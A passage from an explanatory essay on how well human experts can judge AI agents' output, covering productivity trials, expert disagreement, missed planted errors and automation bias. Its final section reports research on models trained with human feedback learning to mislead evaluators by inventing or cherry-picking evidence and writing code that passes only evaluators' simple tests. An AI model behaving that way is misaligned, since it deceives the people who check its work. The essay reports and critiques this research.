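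Frey's main example of a loss is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks, most of them an hour or two long, from open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) notes that the programmers believed AI had made them faster.

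The slowdown includes time spent prompting and waiting as well as reviewing, so it doesn't measure review time alone. GDPval's formula helps explain how a slowdown of that size could occur. With a win rate like GPT-5's, tasks take 19% longer if judging a result takes 58% as long as producing it. That ratio is plausible for people who know a project well, because they can do a small task in it quickly but still have to read everything the AI has changed. Frey cites a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average but hardly helped the most experienced workers. If this pattern is general, it is a problem for the case for human checkers, because the people best equipped to judge a piece of work are often those who gain least from having AI do it.

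The trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a larger one in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR 2026). With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. The interval for the returning programmers runs from 38% less time to 9% more, and the interval for the new ones from 15% less to 9% more, so both include zero.

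METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the estimate.

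Some participants had trouble saying how long a task had taken them because they worked on something else while the agent ran. The formula has a similar problem. If the expert has other work to do while the model runs, only the time spent judging, correcting and giving instructions counts, not the model's running time.

The Work AI Index tried to measure those hours directly by surveying 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. The Work AI Institute, part of the software company Glean, published it with university researchers in June 2026. Respondents said AI saved them 11 hours a week, but that they spent 6.4 hours a week giving AI systems context, supervising them, and finding and fixing their mistakes. In *Botsitting*, rawveg concludes that this work uses up about six of every ten hours AI saves, which would leave a net gain of 4.6 hours a week.

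That subtraction is only correct if the 11 hours were a gross figure. People asked "how much time has AI given back to you?" may well subtract the trouble it causes before they answer. The 6.4 hours also include preparing the AI's work, so they overstate the time spent on checking. METR's first trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them any time. OpenAI says the average user of ChatGPT's business version reports saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, or roughly three to five hours a week. This is close to the net figure from Glean's survey, but it is also self-reported, and both companies sell AI to businesses.

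Firms' own records are not necessarily better. rawveg describes a task that used to take twenty minutes and now takes five minutes of generating and fifteen of checking. The worker has saved no time, but a dashboard that records only how long the AI tool was in use shows a task completed in five minutes. If the worker skips the checking, the colleague who receives the draft may have to spend those fifteen minutes finding out what is wrong with it.

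### Why it is hard to know when to stop checking

Review times vary so much partly because checking has no natural end. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made this point in an article for The Conversation, quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026). People generally know when something they are making is good enough, but a checker has to decide what to examine without knowing whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

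In principle there is a best moment to stop. Suppose a result contains a serious error with probability *p*, and each hour of checking has an even chance of finding the error if there is one. After *n* hours in which the checker has found nothing, the probability that the error is there is

$$\frac{p\,(1/2)^n}{1-p+p\,(1/2)^n}$$

If *p* is 20%, it falls to about 11% after one hour of checking, 6% after two and 3% after three, but never reaches zero. Another hour is worthwhile as long as it is expected to prevent a loss of more than an hour's work. If a missed error would lead to a loss of 50 hours, the first hour of checking prevents an expected loss of five hours and the third prevents one and a half. A fourth would prevent only three quarters of an hour, so the checker should stop after three.

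The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. If a missed error would waste 500 hours, the checker should go on for six hours. If it would waste 50 hours but only 2% of results contain an error, even the first hour of checking isn't worthwhile. A checker seldom knows any of these numbers well. The harm from an error depends on what the customer does with the result. People can estimate the chance of finding an error in an hour only from work whose errors they already know. The error rate has to come from the agent's past results, and where the feedback delay is long, most of those haven't yet been confirmed as right or wrong.

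The limit of 3.7 times therefore applies only while a firm gives every result a full review. As agents make fewer serious errors, it becomes sensible to review each result more briefly or to check only a sample, and the gain can then rise well above 3.7 times. But a firm can justify accepting work unread only if it knows how rarely that kind of work is wrong, and it can't find that out without carefully checking some of it.

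## Whether knowing the field makes a person a good judge

A firm that checks only a sample of its agents' work depends heavily on the person who examines the sample. According to the third premise, that person should know the field, even if they could not have produced the work. *Domain Expertise Has Always Been the Real Moat*, an essay about software work, makes the strongest case for this by comparing two people. A dispatcher at a logistics company can't read code, but sees immediately that no driver can legally work the shift an agent has scheduled. A good engineer who is new to medical billing can build and test a reliable program, yet fail to notice that one of its billing rules is wrong.

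The essay adds that a person with both skills is worth more than someone with only one, because they can turn the legal limit on driving hours into a test and know it is the right test. The essay bases this claim on experience and gives no data. There are data on whether people who know a field get better results from agents, and on whether experts agree when they judge the same work.

### What Anthropic measured in 400,000 sessions

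Anthropic's study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer set questions about each transcript, and they saw only the totals.

The model rated how expert the user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. The rating ignored job titles, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner, and an accountant who has never used Python would still count as an expert when reconciling accounts.

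Suppose the accountant's script wrongly reports an error in the March books because the company wrote a cheque on 31 March and the bank paid it on 2 April. The accountant knows that this delay happens at every month end and that the books are right, and tells Claude which rule to add. A programmer who had never closed a month's books might have moved the payment to April instead, which would have made the totals match but left the March accounts wrong.

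The model also listed the decisions in each session and recorded whether the user or Claude made each one. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write). Deciding what counts as done is the planning decision closest to judging results, but the 70% figure covers all planning decisions together.

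Anthropic measured success by having the model judge whether users had done what they set out to do. *Verified success* also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved change to the project's code) that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions without a clear goal. A session counted as having "hit trouble" if the transcript contained clear evidence of failure, such as an error message, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

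| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions from the same month, on the same subject, with the same kind of work and a similar estimated value, and they account for whether the user worked in software. Experts' advantage in recovering from trouble may be larger than it looks. Anthropic notes that experts hit trouble less often and that their troubled sessions were worth about twice as much as novices' troubled sessions, which suggests harder problems.

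Being a programmer by profession made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software engineers, and managers did slightly better than the engineers. Managers may be good at delegating, or, as Anthropic points out, they may be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for, which counts as a hard sign of success.

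The occupational comparison is only weak evidence for the premise, because occupation is a poor guide to whether somebody can program. Many scientists and financial analysts write code every week. The model also had to guess occupations from clues such as file names and vocabulary, and managed to in only about 70% of sessions. A freelance programmer building a tool for an accountancy firm could easily look like an accountant. Accountants who choose to work with a coding agent are also probably more comfortable with computers than most of their colleagues.

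### Competence matters more than mastery

Verified success rose by at least 13 percentage points from novice to intermediate, but by no more than about five from intermediate to expert. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the field is enough to get most of the benefit.

This is good news for people who hope to direct agents, but less good for anyone who expects deep expertise to command a high price. If an accountant with three years' experience gets nearly the same results as one with twenty, a firm has little reason to pay more for the extra experience. Competent people also far outnumber experts, so experts would face more competition for the same checking work.

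The study may miss part of what masters contribute, though. A master who prevented an error that would have surfaced only at the next audit would get no credit, because the earlier transcript wouldn't show it. Experts also had more to look over, since each of their instructions led Claude to take about 12 actions and produce 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

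Anthropic suggests watching whether the advantage of expertise shrinks over time, because that would mean the models had begun to supply the judgement users now bring. The data end in April 2026, and several stronger models have come out since.

### One transcript for both ratings

The study's main weakness is that the same model rated expertise and success from the same transcript. Asking Claude to run the tests counts towards a user's expertise, and tests that pass count as a hard sign of success. Users who routinely ask for tests would therefore tend to score higher on both, even if their software were no better than anyone else's. The looser measure, at least partial success, doesn't require a hard sign and still shows a gap of about 14 points. But it also depends on the model's reading of the conversation, which may be influenced by how expert the user sounds.

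The study's definition of expertise also includes catching errors. If the accountant had missed the month-end problem, the transcript would have contained one fewer correction, and the model might have rated the accountant lower. An accountant with twenty years' experience who accepts a faulty script without comment leaves little sign of that experience in the transcript. The study therefore can't establish that people who know their field catch more errors, but it does show that people who give precise directions, ask for checks and correct the agent have more sessions that end in apparent success.

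Anthropic did not observe what happened to the work afterwards, so it could not confirm whether the success was real. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had held with coding agents. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns, and only 59% of the code the agents wrote survived into commits. People were therefore judging what they received, yet the agents' code still introduced more security vulnerabilities than code written by people. A commit shows that somebody accepted the work, but the work may still be faulty.

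A smaller study avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who took a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. All had the same agent and thought aloud as they worked. Those who handed more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more data-science expertise more often accepted finishing less, and spent their time breaking the task into parts and closely checking the agent's output.

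With twenty people and one task, the study can't give a precise estimate, and participants chose how much to delegate. But the result bears more directly on premise 3 than anything in the Claude Code data, because it concerns whether the solutions were valid. It also shows that counting finished work can make people who judge carefully look slow.

### How often experts agree

If one expert accepts a contract and another rejects it, the client learns little from either verdict. The *agreement between raters*, which is how often two experts reach the same verdict on the same work, therefore limits how far anyone can rely on a single expert. High agreement does not prove the experts right, since they may share a mistake.

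In OpenAI's GDPval test, two graders agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the AI's product, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders with scores *H*₁ and *H*₂ is the average of

$$1-|H_1-H_2|$$

so a tie and a clear preference count as half an agreement. Two graders who tossed coins between the products would agree half the time, which makes 71% less impressive than it sounds.

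Suppose every comparison had a right answer, there were no ties, and each grader independently found the right answer with probability *a*. Two graders then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so that

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.71$$

This gives *a* ≈ 0.82, so each grader would be wrong about once in every five or six comparisons. That accuracy is respectable for a hard task but too low for one person's verdict to settle anything important.

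Some of the disagreement, however, probably came from graders' different priorities rather than from mistakes. The graders considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Among the models in the 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for the look of its documents and slides, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly. Two graders can rank the same two products in opposite orders without either being wrong, if one cares most about presentation and the other about the numbers.

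Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak products are easier to tell from a professional's and that graders seldom prefer them. Chance also raises agreement when one side usually wins. If two graders each prefer the human's product 87.5% of the time, roughly as they did against GPT-4o, they will agree 78% of the time even if neither looks at the work. As models approach the quality of professionals, this extra agreement disappears, and experts have to decide between two good products.

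### A statistic that depends on how different the work is

Studies that use rating scales usually report agreement as an *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC. It is the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the pieces of work:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{work}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{work}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here σ²<sub>work</sub> is the variance between the pieces of work, σ²<sub>rater</sub> is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and σ²<sub>rest</sub> is all other variance, including careless slips and a rater's particular view of a particular piece. If the raters always give identical scores, the ICC is 1. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

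A low ICC can mean that the raters are far apart or that the pieces of work are much alike. Suppose σ²<sub>work</sub> is 1 and the other two variances are 0.25 and 0.75, which gives an ICC of 0.5. If more uniform work reduces σ²<sub>work</sub> to 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.2, although the raters are as careful as before.

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI research plans by giving six models the same assignment, to work out how gene activity might predict which lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Some runs had access to a package of "skills", or reusable instructions and analysis routines, and others did not. Two experts rated all 21 results on a seven-point scale without knowing which runs had access to the skills.

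Results produced with the skills scored 5.50 on average and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39 points. But the two experts' ratings of the same result differed by 0.67 points on average, and the ICC was −0.15, which means their ratings were in effect unrelated. Although a true share of variance can't be negative, the estimate can fall below zero in a small sample of similar results, because it subtracts the variation that disagreement alone would produce from the variation between the results.

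The experts' scores were not far apart, however. But two people who give nearly everything a 5 or a 6 will rarely differ by more than a point, even if they disagree completely about which results deserve the 6. A disagreement of 0.67 points also doesn't rule out a real difference of 0.39, because individual errors tend to cancel out in an average. With 21 results, they did not cancel enough for the experts to establish whether the skills helped: the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.90. Yao and colleagues, who work for the company that publishes the skills, call the result exploratory.

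In the same study, biomedical reviewers who were not specialists in the subject also rated the results. For one model, Kimi K2.6, their ratings were 1.68 points higher with the skills, while the experts saw no improvement. Yao and colleagues suggest that the skills made the work more readable and better organised without resolving the experts' concerns about evidence and validation. Premise 3 would predict this, but the evidence is three results from one model. Nobody checked whether the proposed genes were biologically plausible, so it is unknown which group's ratings were more accurate.

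### Psychiatrists with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind such disagreement. They wrote messages that people with mental-health problems might send to a chatbot, and collected 360 replies from four AI models. Three psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes. Each then rated every reply separately on eight five-point scales, such as correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

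The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales and was 0.269 for all ratings pooled, so only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the replies. Averaged over the scales, ratings were roughly half a point from the three psychiatrists' mean, so the ICC may again be low partly because the replies were much alike.

The psychiatrists' scores were far apart, though, on the scale for whether the AI made its own limits clear. The psychiatrist the paper calls Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C said that the AI had to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional to earn a high mark. A was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

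Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B worried that a safe but cold reply would drive people away before they sought help. C thought a reply suitable in one culture might be completely wrong in another. All three positions are legitimate in psychiatry, and the researchers argue that averaging the scores produces a number that reflects no psychiatrist's judgement.

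This explanation is well supported for the scale on limits and less so elsewhere. The interviews took place after the rating, so each psychiatrist may have looked for a principle to fit scores they had already given. Nobody rated a reply twice, so the study can't show how often a psychiatrist would have disagreed with their own earlier rating. Jafari and colleagues also describe the two harm scales inconsistently, once with 5 as the best mark and once with 5 as the most harmful. They take C's averages on those scales, which were above 4.7, to mean that C saw more danger than the others did, but if 5 was the best mark, C saw less.

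The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention deficit disorder. The difference was statistically significant but only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They could not find out who was right, because the quality of a reply depends on whether the person goes on to seek help and recover, which may take years to become clear. Jafari and colleagues cite research showing that even with real patients, clinicians predict suicide only marginally better than chance. Long experience in a field doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting outcomes, particularly if they seldom learn how their cases ended.

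### What disagreement means for the checker's job

Disagreement that comes from mistakes is noise, and adding judges reduces it. If each of three graders is right 82% of the time and they err independently, their majority verdict is right about 92% of the time. But in GDPval one expert needed 109 minutes to judge a result, so three would need 327 minutes, while doing the whole task takes 404. Even with a perfect agent, using three graders for every result lowers the greatest possible speedup from 3.7 times to 1.2. Psychiatric replies would need even more judges. If all the disagreement about them were noise, averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists would raise the ICC from 0.27 to 0.53, and reaching 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists.

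Adding judges doesn't help when they disagree about what counts as good. A panel of people like A would pass most of the replies that a panel of people like C would fail, however large the panels were. Somebody has to choose the standard first, and it isn't obvious that an expert should. A hospital that offers a chatbot to its patients, or the regulator that licenses it, has a better claim than an expert to decide how often the bot must say that it is not a professional.

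The choice of standard can also remove the need for expert judges. Once the hospital has decided that every reply must contain a reminder, anyone, or a simple program, can check whether a reply contains one. The hospital needs a psychiatrist's knowledge mainly when choosing the rule. The same is true of the accountant's rule about cheques that clear in the following month.

Where no such rule exists, an expert can reliably say only whether work meets that expert's own standard, though experts can often spot outright errors that a layperson would miss. Another expert might not accept the same work, so a firm that hires one judge is also choosing that person's view of what good work is. The firm would do well to learn that view before the judging starts. Similarly, Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts in studies like theirs state their clinical approach before they start rating.

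Agents can also affect how much experts agree. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyse data with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, two options were defensible, and a coin flip determined which one the agent argued for. The analysts, who did not know this, chose the option it argued for 86% of the time. At that rate, two analysts deciding independently would agree about 76% of the time if their agents argued for the same option, and about 24% of the time if their agents argued for different ones.

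Neither choice was wrong, so the analysts made no error by following the agent. But if a firm's experts all use the same agent, the firm could see them agree more often and conclude that they had become more reliable. Asking the experts how they reached their verdicts might not correct that impression. More than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This also makes it harder to interpret the finding that people make 70% of planning decisions in Claude Code, because a user who states a decision in a transcript may have got it from the agent.

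## Why subtle errors get past people who check

Following an agent's argument is harmless when every option is defensible, but it lets an error through when the agent is wrong. Premise 4 requires careful judges to catch the errors that matter, and at least four things can stop them. The error may be small. Errors may be so rare that the checker stops looking hard. The checker may trust the machine over their own judgement. And a system trained on people's approval may keep making the mistakes that people don't notice.

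A firm doesn't know how many errors its checkers miss, because it can count only the ones they catch. Researchers get around this with *planted errors*, mistakes they put into a result on purpose.

### Small errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos. The system gives each video a mark from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and a suitable pace for the intended student, and explains each mark. Twelve experts, all with teaching experience, first scored twelve videos on their own. They then saw the AI's marks and reasons, rated their agreement with each mark from 1 to 5, and could change their own marks. The researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of its marks had been altered by two points or more. The researchers analysed 26 altered marks that a viewer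 could recognise as wrong from the video.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and only 55% of four-point errors, which turn the lowest possible mark into the highest or the reverse. They also objected to 10% of the marks that the AI had got right.

Dong and colleagues summarise the experts' ability to tell wrong marks from right ones as a ROC AUC of 0.77. The ROC curve shows how the share of errors caught rises with the share of false alarms as a checker becomes readier to object, and the AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct mark, with ties counting half:

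$$\text{AUC}=P(r_{\text{planted}}<r_{\text{correct}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{planted}}=r_{\text{correct}})$$

Here *r* is the expert's agreement rating. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. The share of errors the experts catch depends on which ratings count as objections, so an AUC of 0.77 does not mean that they caught 77% of the errors. If a lukewarm rating of 3 also counted as an objection, they would catch more errors but raise more false alarms.

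The AUC also doesn't account for how common errors are, which affects how many of a checker's objections are justified. About a quarter of the marks in this analysis were wrong, so with a catch rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, about six in ten objections were justified. If only 2% of the marks had been wrong, the same rates would have produced about nine justified objections and 98 false alarms per 1,000 marks. A checker who is wrong in eleven out of twelve objections may well stop raising them.

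Some of the missed errors may have looked like differences of opinion. When the experts scored on their own, their marks for the same item typically varied by about a point, so a mark two points off might have seemed strict or generous but not wrong. The catch rates could be higher for errors of plain fact, but people who don't know the subject can miss those too. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. Catching this error required knowledge of biology, and the experts specialized in teaching. The AI noticed the mistake, but all twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

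The experts rarely changed their own marks, even where they distrusted the AI's. They revised 21% of their marks where the AI's mark was a planted error and 17% where it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. But the experts had already given their own marks independently, so an expert who thought the AI was wrong had no reason to revise. They rarely moved their marks toward the planted errors. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors did so, or about 11 of 312 ratings.

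Office reviewers often lack this protection. A reviewer who receives a finished draft has no earlier verdict of their own to keep, and the draft goes out unless they object. The 44% figure is more relevant to that situation.

### Rare errors

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that volunteers missed rose fourfold. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It also appears when targets are less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% of targets or more when no more than 10% of images contain one. If an agent succeeds nine times out of ten, about 10% of the results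 its checker sees contain errors.

Trained professionals are also affected. Breast screening in North America finds cancer in only three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed almost as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session, in which cancer was common.

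In their daily work, the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, a much higher percentage than in the separate session. The cancers were the same in both settings, so harder cases can't explain the difference. The radiologists presumably knew that the separate session was part of a study, though, so they may also have looked more carefully.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists similar findings for American airport security officers, and for drivers, who are more likely to miss a road hazard when hazards are rare.

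When targets are rare, people seem to miss them mainly because they stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked near more than a third of the cancers they missed. In some experiments, people also press the "absent" button too quickly out of habit, after pressing it hundreds of times.

Stopping early can be sensible when errors are rare, because an extra hour of checking is worth less. It becomes a problem when the harm from a missed error far outweighs the effort of looking, as with a missed cancer.

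In these experiments, people looked for things in pictures. A similar effect is likely when a lawyer reviews a contract, because the lawyer also decides when to stop reading. But the increase may not be fourfold, because a contradiction between two clauses isn't visible at a single spot on the page and the lawyer has to reason to find it.

Firms will find the effect hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Breaking up the work with bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done was the only remedy that improved detection of rare targets, but it also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when finding them earned a larger reward than finding common ones, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward. *Comparing Breast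 Screening Protocols* found that slipping test cases into the work improved detection no more than having a second person screen it.

A firm could copy the remedy that worked by occasionally giving its reviewers a batch of work full of planted errors, then showing them what they had missed. The time spent on these batches would produce no usable work, and the reviewers would probably wrongly send back more good results afterwards.

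### Too much trust in the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer that one would reject if one fully used one's own judgement. The worry goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. As Cyprus Mail's *AI adoption highlights need for human oversight skills* explains, machines take over the routine work, and people are left to handle rare, complex situations and supervise a system they seldom see fail. They may also lose skill from lack of practice.

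*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the model GPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

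The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, the doctors did about 28 points worse on those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the AI was optional and about 70% of the doctors chose to use it.

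The trial doesn't show how much of the loss was automation bias in the strict sense. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so the doctors with flawed advice may have done worse partly because they had less help. A third group without AI would have shown whether the flawed advice led doctors to abandon diagnoses they would have reached alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports such an effect in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy was significantly lower with incorrect AI advice than with no AI advice. The same review cites evidence that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, which is when a firm most needs an independent judgement.

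PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study by Biro and colleagues of a task closer to office work. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and could edit the replies before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors failed to correct two-thirds of these four. For each one, at least 13 doctors missed the error, and only one doctor corrected all four. In a survey, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

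The practising doctors in this study were handling ordinary questions from patients, and they approved most of the faulty drafts. Nobody reviewed drafts written by people for comparison, so some of these misses may come from haste or from errors that are hard to spot in any draft. A harmful reply does the patient the same harm whatever the reason it was missed.

Experience helps people catch errors, but not enough to rely on. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists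 and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

### Whether expertise protects doctors from persuasive explanations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about experts. They ran one experiment with 623 people without medical training and another with 153 primary care doctors. The untrained participants tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An AI also classified each photograph, getting ten right and two wrong. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation, such as a map of the image regions the answer was based on or a paragraph written by a language model.

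The written explanations had the strongest effect in both directions. Compared with judging alone, participants who read them gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. With only the AI's answer, they gained 8.6 and lost 14.6. The losses meet the strict definition of automation bias, because people gave up correct answers they had reached by themselves.

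On average, though, the untrained participants were better off with the AI. With written explanations, deferring paid as long as

$$13.4\,p > 21.1\,(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right. That holds above roughly 61%, and the AI was right in 83%. Deference can therefore raise the average quality of work and still make people useless as checkers, since someone who always agrees with the AI catches none of its errors.

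The doctors had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong AI suggestions hardly affected their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' training and experience. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a firewall.

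The evidence for this firewall is weaker than it looks. Without AI, the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have dropped by 21 points.

Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, and found more "deferential" participants among them, meaning people who were right only when the AI was right. But this label also fits someone who ignores the AI and doesn't know the disease in the photographs that the AI got wrong. The students may have trusted the AI more than the doctors did, known less about the diseases, or both.

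Even the doctors were more deferential when they saw the AI's answer with a written explanation before forming their own view. The share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher than when they decided first. Final accuracy over all cases did not differ between the two orders. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

This advice is hard to follow when the job is checking finished work, because the expert receives the AI's version. An expert who forms a complete view first has done the whole task, and the firm has saved nothing. A partial view may be enough. The accountant can estimate the year's total before opening the agent's budget, and the lawyer can list the five risks a contract must cover before reading the draft. This would take a few minutes and give each of them something of their own to compare with the agent's work.

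Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot called PreA prepared material for consultations between real patients and specialists. The researchers then tested whether a program could distinguish notes by doctors who had this help from notes by doctors who did not. The program did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show how many errors doctors would have caught.

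### Errors that survive because nobody notices them

Developers train many language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers with higher predicted ratings. If people rate a wrong answer highly because it looks right, training rewards that answer too.

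In theory, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach a model to mislead. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, co-authored by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proves that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when the people giving feedback see only part of what the AI does. The proof shows what the incentives are, but not how often real training follows them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seems to show the effect in practice. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write short programs. Evaluators judged the models' work before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs.

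After models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human evaluators approved more of their work, although it was hardly more often correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. Their programs passed the simple tests that evaluators tend to write but failed on harder inputs, and the code was less readable than before training.

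Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They repeated one of the experiments without the bugs and found no support for the original claims. They say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that this re-test is not comprehensive, but they consider the bugs serious enough on their own to threaten the conclusions. The increase from 41.0% to 65.1% is therefore not a sound estimate of what ordinary RLHF does.

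Even if training never teaches a model to mislead and the checkers don't change, the remaining errors will become harder to find on average. Developers fix the faults that people report, and firms rewrite their instructions after a mistake has caused trouble. Both remove visible errors faster than hidden ones, so hidden errors make up a growing share of those that remain.

### A worked example with invented numbers

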